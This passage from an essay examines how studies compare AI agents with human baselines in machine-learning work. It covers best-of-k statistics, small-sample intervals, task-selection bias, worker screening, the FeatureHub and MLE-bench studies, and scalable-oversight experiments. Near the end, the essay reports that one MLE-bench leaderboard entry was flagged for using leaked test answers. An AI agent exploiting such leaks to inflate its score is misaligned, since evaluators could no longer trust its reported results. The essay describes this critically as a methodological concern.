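They also ran three agents side by side on the same machine. The best hidden result rose by 2.5 points, but the result the agents picked rose by only 1.3, which is well within the uncertainty. More attempts produced better models but didn't make them much easier to identify. People may be better at identifying them. In *TasteVal*, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

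Someone who can't check results will care more about the probability that every attempt succeeds, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *Humanity's First Exam* uses both measures on groups of four closely related puzzles, with four attempts at each. For the top five models, the estimated chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds is 100%, and the chance that all 16 succeed ranges from 80.5% to 92.4%.

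When results are scores rather than passes and failures, the builder with the best single attempt may not have the best average. On the forecasting task in *1GC-7RC*, Opus 4.7 had the best average over five runs, but Kimi K2.6 had the best single run. Costs can also differ greatly. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), counting the best of three attempts, Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at a mean cost of $89.90 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. For the same money, GPT-5.5 could have made about five times as many attempts, and it might well have scored higher than Opus 4.7.

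Comparisons can easily take the best attempt on one side only. *TasteVal* compared each model's six runs per task with the best attempt from two or more experts, which is a higher bar than a typical expert's attempt. In *AppSci-Bench*, the AI system's score was the mean of three builds, and on most tasks it trailed the stronger of two people. But if three equally good builders each make one attempt, any one of them has about a two-in-three chance of trailing the better of the other two, so a system as good as the people would probably have trailed too. On three tasks, though, the system did no better than either person. Its mean also excluded failed builds, which makes the system look better than it is.

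### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Twelve workers each get four hours, at $40 an hour, to raise a classifier above a set accuracy, and six succeed. An agent run takes 30 minutes, costs $8 and succeeds 15% of the time.

| What is equal | Agent runs per worker | Chance that at least one run succeeds | Workers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 15% | 50% |
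| Hours | 8 | 73% | 50% |
| Money | 20 | 96% | 50% |

The chance that at least one of eight agent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73%. One worker costs $160, which pays for 20 runs, and the chance that at least one of those succeeds is about 96%. The same data can therefore support the claim that a person is more than three times as likely to succeed as the agent, if the agent gets one run, or that the agent is nearly twice as likely to succeed as a person, if it gets 20.

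Comparing single attempts is right for a client who can't check the result and will use whatever comes back. Comparing at equal cost is right for a client who can check results, has $160 to spend and doesn't mind whether a worker or the AI does the work. A comparison at equal hours is harder to interpret, because eight AI runs take four hours in sequence but could all finish within half an hour in parallel, when the workers would have barely started.

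The equal-money figure also depends on prices that change quickly. At $40 a run, $160 would buy four runs and the agent's chance would be 48%, about the same as a worker's. *TasteVal* reports cutting one part of its agents' API costs roughly fivefold by reusing stored prompts more efficiently, with no measured effect on performance. If a study gives hours, tokens and prices separately, readers can recalculate the figure later.

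All the figures above 15% assume that the agent or its user can tell which run passed. If they pick a run at random, the chance of success stays at 15% for any number of runs. If they pick using a decent but imperfect validation score, the chance for eight runs would fall between 15% and 73%.

They also assume that 15% is the success rate on this particular task. Many studies report only an average over tasks, in which case extra runs may help much less. An agent that always succeeds on 15% of tasks and never on the rest has both an average and a best-of-eight rate of 15%. An agent with no chance on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on each of the others also averages 15%, but its best-of-eight rate is 47%. Cunningham's view that agents either do a task cheaply or can't do it at all suggests that real agents are closer to these cases than to a uniform 15%. Researchers should therefore estimate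 best-of-k for each task before averaging.

There is also the question of how well 12 workers can establish the 50%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for success rates from small samples, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 out of 12 it runs from about 25% to 75%. The agent's 73% at equal hours falls inside this range, so the study can't say whether eight runs are better or worse than one worker. With 16 workers and eight successes, the interval would be 28% to 72%, which only just excludes 73%.

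Even this calculation treats the agent's 15% success rate as exact. If it came from 3 successes in 20 runs, its own interval would be 5% to 36%, and the chance of at least one success in eight runs could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. The chance in 20 runs could be as low as 66%, so the result at equal cost would also be less secure than 96% suggests. More agent runs would narrow these ranges cheaply, whereas each additional worker costs $160.

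### What three workers can show

Studies of long tasks often have only two or three people per task, because each attempt is expensive. Even if all three succeed, that is weak evidence that people in general can do the task. The usual textbook confidence interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty. Its width depends on the variation between results, so three identical results give an interval from 100% to 100%.

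The exact interval instead contains the success rates that could plausibly have produced this result. If only 29% of workers could do the task, three random workers would all succeed about 2.5% of the time (0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29), which is the conventional cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval, so the interval runs from about 29% to 100%. The exact method is conservative by design, and the Wilson interval would start at 44%, but both allow for the possibility that most workers would fail. Under the exact method, it takes six successes out of six to show that more than half would succeed. Two successes out of three give an interval from 9% to 99%, which rules out almost nothing.

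*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that textbook confidence intervals are wrong for many AI tests because they assume a large number of independent results. It found that the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results to see how much the average varies, also does badly on small samples. With three successes out of three, every resample is also three successes, so the average never varies. *Humanity's First Exam* had the same problem with a much larger sample. Several models had a perfect best-of-four score on all 136 groups of puzzles, so for that measure the researchers switched to the Wilson interval, which gives a lower limit of 97.3%.

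Researchers may try to get around a shortage of workers by giving each one several tasks. This helps, but less than the number of results suggests, because a worker who does well on one task will probably do well on the next. If ρ is the correlation between results from the same worker, and each worker does m tasks, N results are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three workers who do four tasks each produce 12 results. With a correlation of 0.5, these are worth about five. If the correlation were 1, so that each worker either passed everything or failed everything, they would be worth three.

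The same formula applies to similar tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation between a model's results on related puzzles was 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. Its 544 puzzles come in groups of four, so they provide about as much information as 340 to 430 unrelated puzzles. Versions of a classification problem that share a dataset would probably be much more alike than these puzzles, since anyone who finds a good feature for one version can use it in the others.

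A thousand runs on a single dataset would measure an agent's success rate on that dataset very precisely but give little information about its success rate on others. In *TasteVal*, the ratio of expert to model computing time often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more. *TasteVal* calculated its intervals by resampling tasks and then runs within each task, and found that the choice of tasks contributed most of the uncertainty. Because there were only eight tasks, extra runs of the same models would have narrowed the intervals only slightly. When the budget for people is fixed, hiring different workers for different tasks is usually better than having the same few repeat similar ones, although each task still needs more than one worker to show how much people vary.

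### Tasks kept because people solved them

A human score also depends on how researchers chose the tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, human accuracy rose from 80.3% on the 315 candidate puzzles to 90.8% on the 136 kept for the final benchmark. The researchers first removed the 64 puzzles that fewer than three of four people had solved, then 115 that failed a quality check for problems such as unclear wording or wrong answers.

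The published counts make it possible to separate the effects of the two steps. The first step left 251 puzzles. All four people had solved 159 of them and three had solved the other 92, so 912 of 1,004 answers (90.8%) were correct. The quality check then removed nearly half of these puzzles without changing human accuracy. The whole rise therefore came from the first step, which dropped the puzzles people had done badly on, with only 39% of answers correct.

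Some of the dropped puzzles were surely too hard for a test of easy things, so it was fair to leave them out. But the filter also keeps some puzzles only because the people who tried them were lucky. If half of all people can solve a puzzle, at least three of four people will solve it 31% of the time. When such puzzles stay in the benchmark, their recorded human accuracy averages 80%. Four new people would probably score below 90.8% on the final set, because they would not be as lucky on the same puzzles.

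The filter for models was the opposite, because a puzzle could become a candidate only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The final set therefore favours people in two ways. This suits the benchmark's main purpose, which is to measure how often models fail at things most people find easy, and nearly all the models it ranks came out after the puzzles were written. But the difference between 90.8% and a model's score does not measure a general human advantage. The researchers compare people with models by which categories each finds hard, not by how many answers each gets right.

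In model building, this kind of selection can reverse a result. Suppose freelancers finish six of ten tasks, while an agent finishes five of those six and three of the other four. The agent wins, 80% to 60%. If the researchers then discard the four tasks that the freelancers didn't finish as broken or unreasonable, the freelancers win, 100% to 83%. Some of the four may really be broken, as may some of the tasks that *SUPER* discarded. But researchers can check tasks for faults without relying on whether people finished them, and they can publish results for the discarded tasks too. If they want to keep only tasks that people can do, they should hire one group to choose the tasks and another to set the baseline.

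Selection affects times as well as scores. METR averages its human times over successful attempts only, which leaves out everyone who worked for hours and then gave up. A hard task can therefore look quicker than it is for the typical person who tries it.

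## Controlled experiments on skill and on who directs the work

A human baseline depends on who the people are and which tasks stay in the test. Two controlled experiments measured parts of this. One compared builders with different amounts of experience, keeping nearly everything else the same. The other varied whether a person or an AI model directed the work.

### Thirty-one people tune the same network

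In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune the same image classifier. The participants were not crowd workers, and the experiment predates AI agents that could do this work. The team recruited beginners through posters and email groups, and more experienced people through its own deep learning course for master's students and researchers.

Everyone worked on the same network and data, with the same GPU, time limit of 120 minutes and random seed. Sharing a seed kept chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values, the same for all participants. Each person could change 15 settings, such as how many times the network goes through the training images. They had to choose four of these themselves, and the other 11 started at common default values. They watched each training run on a web page, could stop it early, and saw its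 validation accuracy at the end. The researchers hid the names of the dataset and the network so that nobody could reuse settings they already knew to work. They then trained the network ten times with each person's final settings, using a different seed each time, and measured its accuracy on 500 test images.

The study measured experience as the number of months a person had worked with deep learning. The rank correlation between experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean that both put people in exactly the same order. This is strong for such a crude measure, but it leaves most of the variation in rank unexplained, since 0.60 squared is 0.36. More experienced people also needed fewer attempts to reach 25% and 50% accuracy. The 11 participants classed as experts had more than nine months of experience, which is a modest standard. Another 12 had less than nine months, and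 eight had none. Even among the experts, accuracy could differ by as much as five percentage points.

Most participants with some experience kept the 11 defaults in their first attempt, while beginners started changing them immediately. Everyone who began with the defaults finished above 50%. Participants could give a reason for each choice, and beginners mostly selected "It is just a guess". One line in the instructions, advising people to start with the defaults, might therefore close part of the gap. Nobody tested this, but if it's right, a baseline from beginners would depend heavily on what the researchers told them.

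Anand and colleagues also trained the network with 320 random combinations of settings. These averaged 41.8%, compared with 55.9% for the participants' final choices. This doesn't show that people search better than chance, because each participant chose from about 15 attempts, while the 41.8% is an average of single random attempts. If one random combination in five scored above 55.9%, a program that tried 15 would find at least one about 96% of the time. One in five is plausible because the random results varied widely (standard deviation 24.3 points). A fair comparison would have given random search the same two hours that participants had.

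The researchers advise others to publish their final settings and to put as much effort into tuning the methods they compare against as into tuning their own. They also warn that a record score may come from a skilled person or a huge amount of computing rather than a better method. The advice on equal effort also applies to researchers who compare an agent with people.

Few participants scored near the average of 55.9% either, as the standard deviation was 26.3 points. An agent that scored 60% would beat the human average in this study but might still lose to most people with a year's experience. Researchers who hire a mixed group should therefore publish each person's score and experience. The study covered one dataset, one network and one step of model building, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

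### Self-reports, profiles and ratings

Years of experience are easy to ask for, but they become less informative as they increase. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier test in which 65 professional developers solved 19 Java tasks over two days. The correlation between experience and skill was largest in the first year and disappeared after about four. If machine learning is similar, requiring two years of experience would exclude beginners, but requiring ten instead of five would do little to select for skill.

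People may also claim skills they don't have. Danilova and colleagues gave 16 multiple-choice questions to 50 students and professionals who they knew could program, and to 52 workers on the Clickworker platform whose profiles listed programming as a skill. The lowest-scoring known programmer outscored 42% of the Clickworkers. Seven Clickworkers answered "I don't program" when asked about their level. Some of the others may have been honest, since a person who writes Excel formulas or web pages may well call that programming.

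Other platforms have the same problem. Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024), in *Are You a Real Software Engineer?*, note that Prolific doesn't verify the skills people report. In two of their studies, only about 48% of applicants passed screening. In *Human feedback for Agentic AI training and evaluation*, Prolific now advertises a pool of domain experts as "credentialed and verified". This may help, but a credential doesn't measure skill either. Studies that need a more specialised skill can end up with very few participants. Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, needed Node.js programmers. From 680 responses, they found 55 people who met their criteria, and 10 took part.

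A portfolio is evidence of past work, but researchers can more easily verify that the work exists than who did it. One team that Danilova and colleagues contacted had asked app developers to name their apps and then checked that the apps were real. Certificates are weaker evidence. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?* (2024) found that language models excelled at obtaining online programming certificates, and it recommends adding interviews, practical assessments or real projects.

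On freelance marketplaces, researchers can also look at ratings from past clients. But *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average ratings rose over time in five online marketplaces. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace to clients applying lower standards. Clients were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public, probably because a bad public rating harms the freelancer. When nearly everyone has a top score, ratings can identify a few people to avoid but can't separate good from excellent. Ratings also measure client satisfaction, which depends on price, manners and punctuality as well as skill.

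### Entrance tests and trial tasks

An entrance test checks knowledge directly. Danilova and colleagues recruited another 47 Clickworkers who didn't claim to program to find out how well their test resisted cheating. They offered these workers €2 for each correct answer, however they found it. The table shows the share of correct answers to five of the questions.

| Question | Known programmers | Workers who listed programming | Non-programmers | Non-programmers paid to pass |
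|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website used most when programming | 100% | 58% | 6% | 62% |
| What a compiler does | 100% | 79% | 33% | 77% |
| What a recursive function is | 100% | 79% | 30% | 77% |
| Which part of some code is the parameter | 100% | 63% | 13% | 28% |
| What a short program returns | 94% | 46% | 7% | 26% |

The first three answers are easy to look up, so Danilova and colleagues recommend a time limit of 30 to 60 seconds for such questions. The last two require reading code, and most of the paid non-programmers still got them wrong. Suppose 42 of 100 applicants can't program but try to pass both code-reading questions anyway. If passing one were unrelated to passing the other, about three of the 42 would get in. If the same people tended to pass both, as many as 11 could get in.

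These figures predate ChatGPT. With a chatbot, most of the 42 would probably pass. Alami and colleagues stopped using quiz questions for this reason. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024) also dropped the usual test. It mixed three questions with known answers in with the real ones, and excluded four of 64 participants. Hidden questions can detect bad work, but they can't show whether good work came from a person or a chatbot.

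Researchers still use quizzes to screen participants. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026) used three of Danilova and colleagues' questions, including one that asks which obscure programming languages a person knows, when nearly all the languages are fake. Danilova and colleagues had advised against this question because 40 of the 47 paid non-programmers avoided the fake languages. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) showed code as images, reasoning that ChatGPT limits free questions about images. This is a weak defence, since participants can pay for a chatbot or retype a few lines. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four Prolific surveys and found suspected AI-written answers that had passed knowledge questions and attention checks.

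A trial task comes closest to the real work, but it takes more time and may put off good candidates. Danilova and colleagues describe a study of Android developers that began with a short programming task. Applicants complained that it took too long, and the researchers replaced it with five multiple-choice questions. For their third study, Alami and colleagues asked applicants to write a small function, such as one that reverses a piece of text, and warned them that an AI detector would check it. Of the 200 people who submitted, 197 passed, but 30% dropped out. The researchers suspect that most of those who left were unqualified and feared losing their payment. Some may have disliked the task or distrusted the detector, which was ChatGPT. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) used a similar screening, with a programming task and ChatGPT as the detector.

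For model building, a better trial would give applicants a small dataset and an hour with the study's own tools. *SUPER* did something close to this with its pilot task. Applicants should have the same access to AI as in the study. If the study allows AI assistants, a trial that forbids them selects for a different skill.

As with validation scores, the highest trial scores are partly due to luck, so they shouldn't count towards the baseline. Researchers should report how many applicants they rejected, because a group chosen with a filter like Reid and colleagues', which only 8% passed, doesn't represent people on the platform. No general test measures familiarity with a particular codebase, which a skilled contractor may lack and an insider may have.

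### When the best participants are the wrong ones

Some studies need people who lack a skill. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people can get reliable answers from an AI model that knows more than they do but makes mistakes. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. The design requires a model that is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts.

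They hired ten people through Surge AI, the company that later supplied the safety researchers for Chen and colleagues. Five answered difficult exam questions, and the other five had only five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Everyone answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it.

When people worked without help, one person in each group scored far higher than the rest. On the exam questions, the top scorer got 84% and the other four averaged 57%. On the stories, the top scorer got 89% and the others averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues excluded both top scorers, who also beat the model's best result. With the chatbot's help, the remaining people averaged 75% on the exam questions and 77% on the stories, compared with 66% and 67% for the model alone at its best.

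There is a good case for the exclusion, because the study tested whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, and these two could beat it on their own. Bowman and colleagues also couldn't entirely rule out cheating, although their other contact with the two suggested real talent for trivia and speed-reading. They disclosed both the scores and their reasons for the exclusion.

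The objection to excluding the two people is mainly about timing. The scores that identified them came from the last stage of the experiment and were also part of the unassisted baseline. Because these were the highest scores, removing them lowered the unassisted average from about 63% to 57% on the exam questions and from about 57% to 49% on the stories. With all five people included, the model's lead over unassisted people on the exam questions would have been three points instead of eight. Bowman and colleagues concede that the exclusion also makes it harder to notice cases where the chatbot doesn't help. They call this selection effect unavoidable, but a short test on separate questions before the experiment would probably have avoided most of it.

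Two people out of ten are also too many to dismiss as outliers. With a sample this small, the true share of similarly able people in the pool could be anywhere from 6% to 51%. A study of how well hired people build models would have to keep them, since a client could hire them too. A study of whether an agent beats highly skilled people might include only participants like these, if a separate test had identified them. Either rule is reasonable if the researchers choose it before they see the results. Otherwise, they should publish the baseline with and without the people they removed.

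### Who gives the instructions

When people and AI work together, the result depends on who does what. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 737 Prolific participants. In vibe coding, a person tells an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do, and the model writes the code. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in SVG, a format that describes drawings as code. Nobody built a machine learning model, and participants didn't need to know how to program.

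An instructor looked at the target picture and the best drawing so far, and wrote what to change. GPT-5 then rewrote the code. In the next round, a selector kept either the new drawing or the previous one, and an instructor continued from there. The process ran for 15 rounds. GPT-5 always wrote the code, so the researchers could compare people and AI models in the other two roles. A separate group of 120 participants rated how closely the drawings matched the targets.

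After the first round, human and AI instructors had done about equally well. After that, the drawings tended to improve when people filled both roles and to get worse when GPT-5 did. These are the average ratings for the last three rounds, with the figures marked "about" worked out from the differences that Hu and colleagues report:

| Instructor | Selector | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
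| Person | Person | about 2.70 |
| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | about 1.68 |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be due to chance, so GPT-5 seems to have been about as good a selector as a person when the instructions came from people. It was a much worse instructor than a person. Mixing people and GPT-5 at random across rounds also gave worse results than people alone, with an average of 2.23 when people took 75% of the rounds and 1.85 when they took 25%. Ten participants who each worked through whole sequences alone did about as well as the groups, so people's advantage didn't depend on pooling ideas.

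People wrote about 18 words per instruction and GPT-5 about 755, so the researchers tested whether length was the problem. When they limited GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words, its drawings still got worse over the rounds. Its short instructions tended to describe the target in detail, while people mostly said what to change.

Some of the gap probably came from unequal information. People saw the finished drawing, but in the main experiment GPT-5 saw only its code. When Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5 the drawing instead, its results stopped getting worse, and the gap to human-led work fell from 1.01 points to 0.59. This drop suggests that seeing the drawing may have mattered, although the test used only ten sequences and Hu and colleagues treat the result as evidence that it didn't. Showing GPT-5 both the code and the drawing didn't help. With Claude Opus 4.5 as instructor and selector, the gap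 was only 0.45 points, so newer models may have closed it.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller human advantage in model building. Human raters decided which drawings were good, so a human instructor could judge progress by eye much as they did. When GPT-5 rated the drawings, human-led and AI-led ones scored almost the same overall. An agent that trains a classifier doesn't need to judge its work as human raters would, because it can use a validation score to check whether the last change helped.

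The role swap is still relevant to AI-assisted baselines, because one freelancer may decide every next step while another lets the AI assistant decide. If these two ways of working produce results as different as they did here, an average over both would be hard to interpret. Researchers could save the conversations and record who proposed each change.

### A crowd that judges the finished models

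An experiment from Prolific is closer to model building, but the crowd only judged the results. In *When does autoresearch need a human?* (Petrova, 2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve a small language model through preference training, which uses pairs of answers, one labelled as better, to make a model favour the better kind. The agent used Karpathy's "autoresearch" program, in which it repeatedly edits the training code, runs it and keeps or discards the change. Its score was the share of unseen pairs on which the trained model's preference matched the label. The untrained model scores 0.500 by definition.

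The agent had 50 attempts, five of which failed for technical reasons. After about eight hours, its final choice scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. One attempt had reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't reproduce that result. A researcher then opened a new session with the same AI model and asked it to review the 50 attempts and propose something new. It suggested training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and using only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Two versions of this scored 0.628 and 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on guidance and didn't suggest a method.

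Prolific then paid 305 participants to compare answers from five models: the untrained one, two from the agent's own run and two from the guided session. The participants made 1,507 comparisons without knowing which model was which. Not counting ties, they preferred the two guided models to the untrained one in 66% and 60% of comparisons. They preferred the agent's own two models to the untrained one in only 52–53%, which could be chance.

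Petrova presents these as the only decisive wins in the study. But the full results in Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* also compare the guided models directly with the best model the agent made alone, and these comparisons were close to even. One guided model won 51% of them and the other 46%, and both 95% intervals include 50%. The guided session clearly raised the automatic score, but the judges didn't clearly prefer its models to the agent's best.

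It's also uncertain how much the human contributed. Early in its run, the agent had listed the added-weights method as a direction to try, but it never tried it. A program that prompted the agent to review its progress every ten attempts might have worked as well, and Petrova suggests testing something like this. The experiment was a single run, so the agent might also have found the method without help in a second run.

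Prolific concludes that the judges corrected the automatic score, because they ranked the 0.628 model above the 0.648 one overall. The evidence for this is weak, because when judges compared the two directly, the 0.648 model won 52% of the time, which is no clear difference. Prolific also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the automatic score and the judges' ranking, but with only four trained models, a random order would do at least that well one time in six. Prolific sells AI developers access to panels of human judges, so it has a commercial interest in finding that developers need them.

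## Paid workers and AI agents measured against competition leaderboards

The people Petrova paid only judged finished models. In an older experiment, freelancers wrote part of the models, and the researchers measured the result against public competitions on Kaggle. Kaggle is a website where companies post a dataset and a prediction problem, and anyone can compete to make the most accurate predictions. A leaderboard ranks the entrants by score. Researchers can score a new model the same way and see where it would have ranked, which gives them a human baseline without hiring anyone to produce it.

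### Forty-one freelancers write features

For *FeatureHub*, Smith, Wedge and Veeramachaneni (2017) hired 41 data scientists on Upwork. They advertised for people with at least basic experience of feature engineering in Python. Each freelancer was paid the hourly rate they proposed, up to $45, so the group ranged from beginners with low rates to more expensive specialists. Each had at most 2.5 hours on the FeatureHub platform for each of two problems. One was to predict the country in which an Airbnb user would make a first booking. The other was to predict the sale price of Russian apartments from data supplied by the bank Sberbank.

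The freelancers did only the feature engineering. A coordinator cleaned and prepared the data beforehand. Each feature was a short Python function that took the dataset and returned one number for every user or apartment, such as 1 if the user was over 30 and 0 otherwise. The platform trained a simple model with the new feature and showed the freelancer how well it predicted. If the freelancer then submitted the feature, a separate server reran the code to check that it worked on data the freelancer hadn't seen. At the end, an AutoML program called auto-sklearn spent six hours choosing and tuning one model that used everybody's features.

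Of the 41 people, 32 submitted at least one feature. The whole group spent 171 hours on the platform, which would have cost about $7,700 before bonuses if everyone had charged the maximum rate. They spent much of that time learning the system. In a survey afterwards, 39% said they had spent at least 40 minutes on tutorials and documentation before starting a problem.

The freelancers produced 1,952 features, but one person wrote 1,444 of them by registering very similar features in a loop, apparently to earn a larger bonus. The other 31 contributors averaged about 16 each. AutoML can ignore features that don't help, so the loop probably did little damage to the models, but it makes the total useless as a measure of how much a paid crowd can do in five hours.

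Smith and colleagues also tested whether collaboration helped by dividing the freelancers into three groups. People in the first group couldn't see each other's work. The second group could search the features that others had submitted and discuss them in a forum. The third had the same tools and could also earn bonuses for using the forum. The bonus pool was worth 25% of base pay per person. In the first two groups, 72% of the bonus depended on the quality of the features and the rest on clear descriptions. In the third group, quality counted for 50%, descriptions for 20% and forum activity for 30%.

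The researchers couldn't separate the effects of these arrangements because individual freelancers differed too much in quality and output. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 14 people, so one very good worker could easily outweigh any benefit from a forum. Even with larger groups, each arrangement would still have produced only one result per problem, because the goal was a single model from each group's combined features. Without a second forum group, nobody can tell how much two forum groups would have differed by chance.

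Participants' own reports suggest that access to other people's features and the forum cut the average time from first login to first submission by about 45 minutes, or 15% of the five hours. On the Sberbank problem, a model built from a whole group's features beat the model from its best single member by 0.06 points. This shows that a group produces more in a few hours than one person does, but not that 14 people working for 2.5 hours are better than one good person working for 35.

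FeatureHub also compares the freelancers' features with those from deep feature synthesis, an algorithm that creates features by combining and summarising the columns of linked tables. Smith and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, with similar features close together. The freelancers' features covered a wider area than the automatic ones, which suggests that people had ideas the algorithm couldn't generate. But a column of random numbers would also differ from the other features, and it would predict nothing. Because the plot measures variety and not accuracy, it can't show whether the freelancers' features were worth paying for.

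### Close in points, low in rank

The combined Airbnb model scored within 0.03 points of the best entry on Kaggle, and the Sberbank model within 0.05. Smith and colleagues describe this as competitive with experts who had worked for weeks or months. But the models ranked 1,089th of 1,461 and 2,067th of 2,536, ahead of only about 25% and 18% of entries. The Sberbank ranking dates from 25 days before the contest closed, so the final gap may well have been larger.

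A gap in points is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the scores of a useless model and an excellent one are. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of what helps research agents improve, lists both scores for several Kaggle contests. The last column of the table below gives the size of a 0.05-point shortfall from a gold medal as a share of the distance between them.

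| Contest | Do-nothing score | Gold-medal score | Share lost by a 0.05 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 1.096 | 0.984 | 45% |
| Cleaning up scanned documents | 0.265 | 0.018 | 20% |
| A practice contest on tabular data, May 2022 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 10% |
| Telling icebergs from ships | 0.693 | 0.114 | 9% |

Lower scores are better in every contest except the third. A gap of 0.05 is nearly half of the possible improvement in the chatbot contest but less than a tenth of it in the iceberg contest. FeatureHub's gaps would be easier to judge if the paper had also reported the score of a model with no useful features.

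Rank can mislead in a different way, because a trivial improvement in score can move a model up hundreds of places in a crowded contest. In the May 2022 contest, the top and median scores were almost the same, so a model 0.05 short of gold would probably have finished below most of the 1,152 teams despite having covered 90% of the distance. Rank also depends on who entered, and a few hundred casual entrants at the bottom improve everyone else's percentile.

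A client will often care about the size of the errors and the speed of delivery rather than either figure. The Sberbank score measures errors on a logarithmic scale, so a score 0.05 higher means that a typical prediction is off by roughly another 5%, or 500,000 roubles on an apartment worth 10 million. This might be acceptable for a rough estimate needed tomorrow, but probably not for a bank that values thousands of homes. Speed was the researchers' main argument for FeatureHub, which could in principle deliver a model in less than a day. Among Kaggle entrants who eventually beat its Airbnb model, 29% needed two days or more after their first submission and the rest were quicker, but these times exclude any work done before that submission.

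### How MLE-bench turns leaderboards into medals

FeatureHub included paid workers but no AI agents. Most later studies that use leaderboards compare AI agents with unpaid competition entrants. The best known is *MLE-bench*, in which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's benchmark of 75 Kaggle contests. They started with 5,673 finished contests, removed those run by the Kaggle community, and checked the remaining 586 by hand.

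Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, the researchers divided the public training data again, usually holding back 10% of it as a new test set. An agent receives the contest description and the data, and has 24 hours on one GPU to produce a file of predictions. It can check that the file is valid, but not how well it scores. A program then scores the file and finds the place it would have taken on the contest's final leaderboard. The medal rules follow Kaggle's own:

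| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

The iceberg contest had 3,330 teams, so an agent needs to place 16th or better for gold and 333rd or better for bronze. In a contest with 50 teams, 20th place is enough for bronze. Under these rules, FeatureHub's models would have needed to place about 146th and 253rd or better in its two contests to win a medal.

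The headline result is the share of attempts that earn any medal. On this all-or-nothing measure, an agent that climbs from 2,000th place to 400th in a large contest gains no credit. The choice of measure can also change which agent looks better. In *MLE-World* (2026), one version of an agent won gold in 11.8% of runs and another in 5.9%, but the second submitted valid predictions more often, and its average percentile among human entrants was 10.4 points higher. There were so few runs that the difference in golds amounted to about three runs. A single contest supplied 17 of the study's 31 golds, and nine contests produced no medals. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on percentiles.

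In 2024, the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested won a medal in 16.9% of contests on average, or 34.1% with the best of eight attempts. By November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported an agent that won medals in 70.7% of contests with a 24-hour limit, matching the best earlier agent listed in the paper. With 48 hours, it won medals in 76.0% of contests, or 57 instead of 53. It finished above the median human entrant in 84% of contests under either limit. These later results come from one run per contest at each limit, so some of the increase from 24 to 48 hours may be luck.

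One agent has an even higher score of 77.78% on *mle bench*, the benchmark's official leaderboard, but its entry is marked for using leaked test answers. The maintainers list four contests in which the files given to agents reveal some or all of the answers. An agent that exploited all four could add up to 5.3 percentage points to its medal rate, as much as *Pro² Agent* gained from its second day. In one of the four, entrants predict which online requests for free pizza succeeded. The gold-medal score there is 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is suspiciously high for predicting strangers' generosity, so some of the human entrants may have found a leak too.

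Developers also differ in the models, hardware and time they give their agents. For this reason, *Praxist* (2026) leaves its results off the public leaderboard and compares only agents run in its own experiments.

Agents get results far sooner than contest entrants do. *ScienceFlow* (2026) had a medal-winning result within four hours in 35 of the 75 contests, counting the best of three runs, while Kaggle contests often last weeks or months. In tests on 30 of the contests, Brilliantov and colleagues found that agents improved quickly at first and levelled off after 5 to 10 hours, with only occasional jumps after that.

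Kaggle requires five gold medals for Grandmaster, its highest rank. The best agent in 2024 averaged seven across the benchmark, and *Pro² Agent* won 19 with its longer limit. Chan and colleagues warn against taking this comparison literally, because the test sets and grading differ slightly from the originals, some of the contests never awarded medals, and agents often have newer technology than the entrants did. For example, the 81 teams that identified birds from recordings in 2013 didn't have today's pretrained audio models.

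### Ten days against ten minutes

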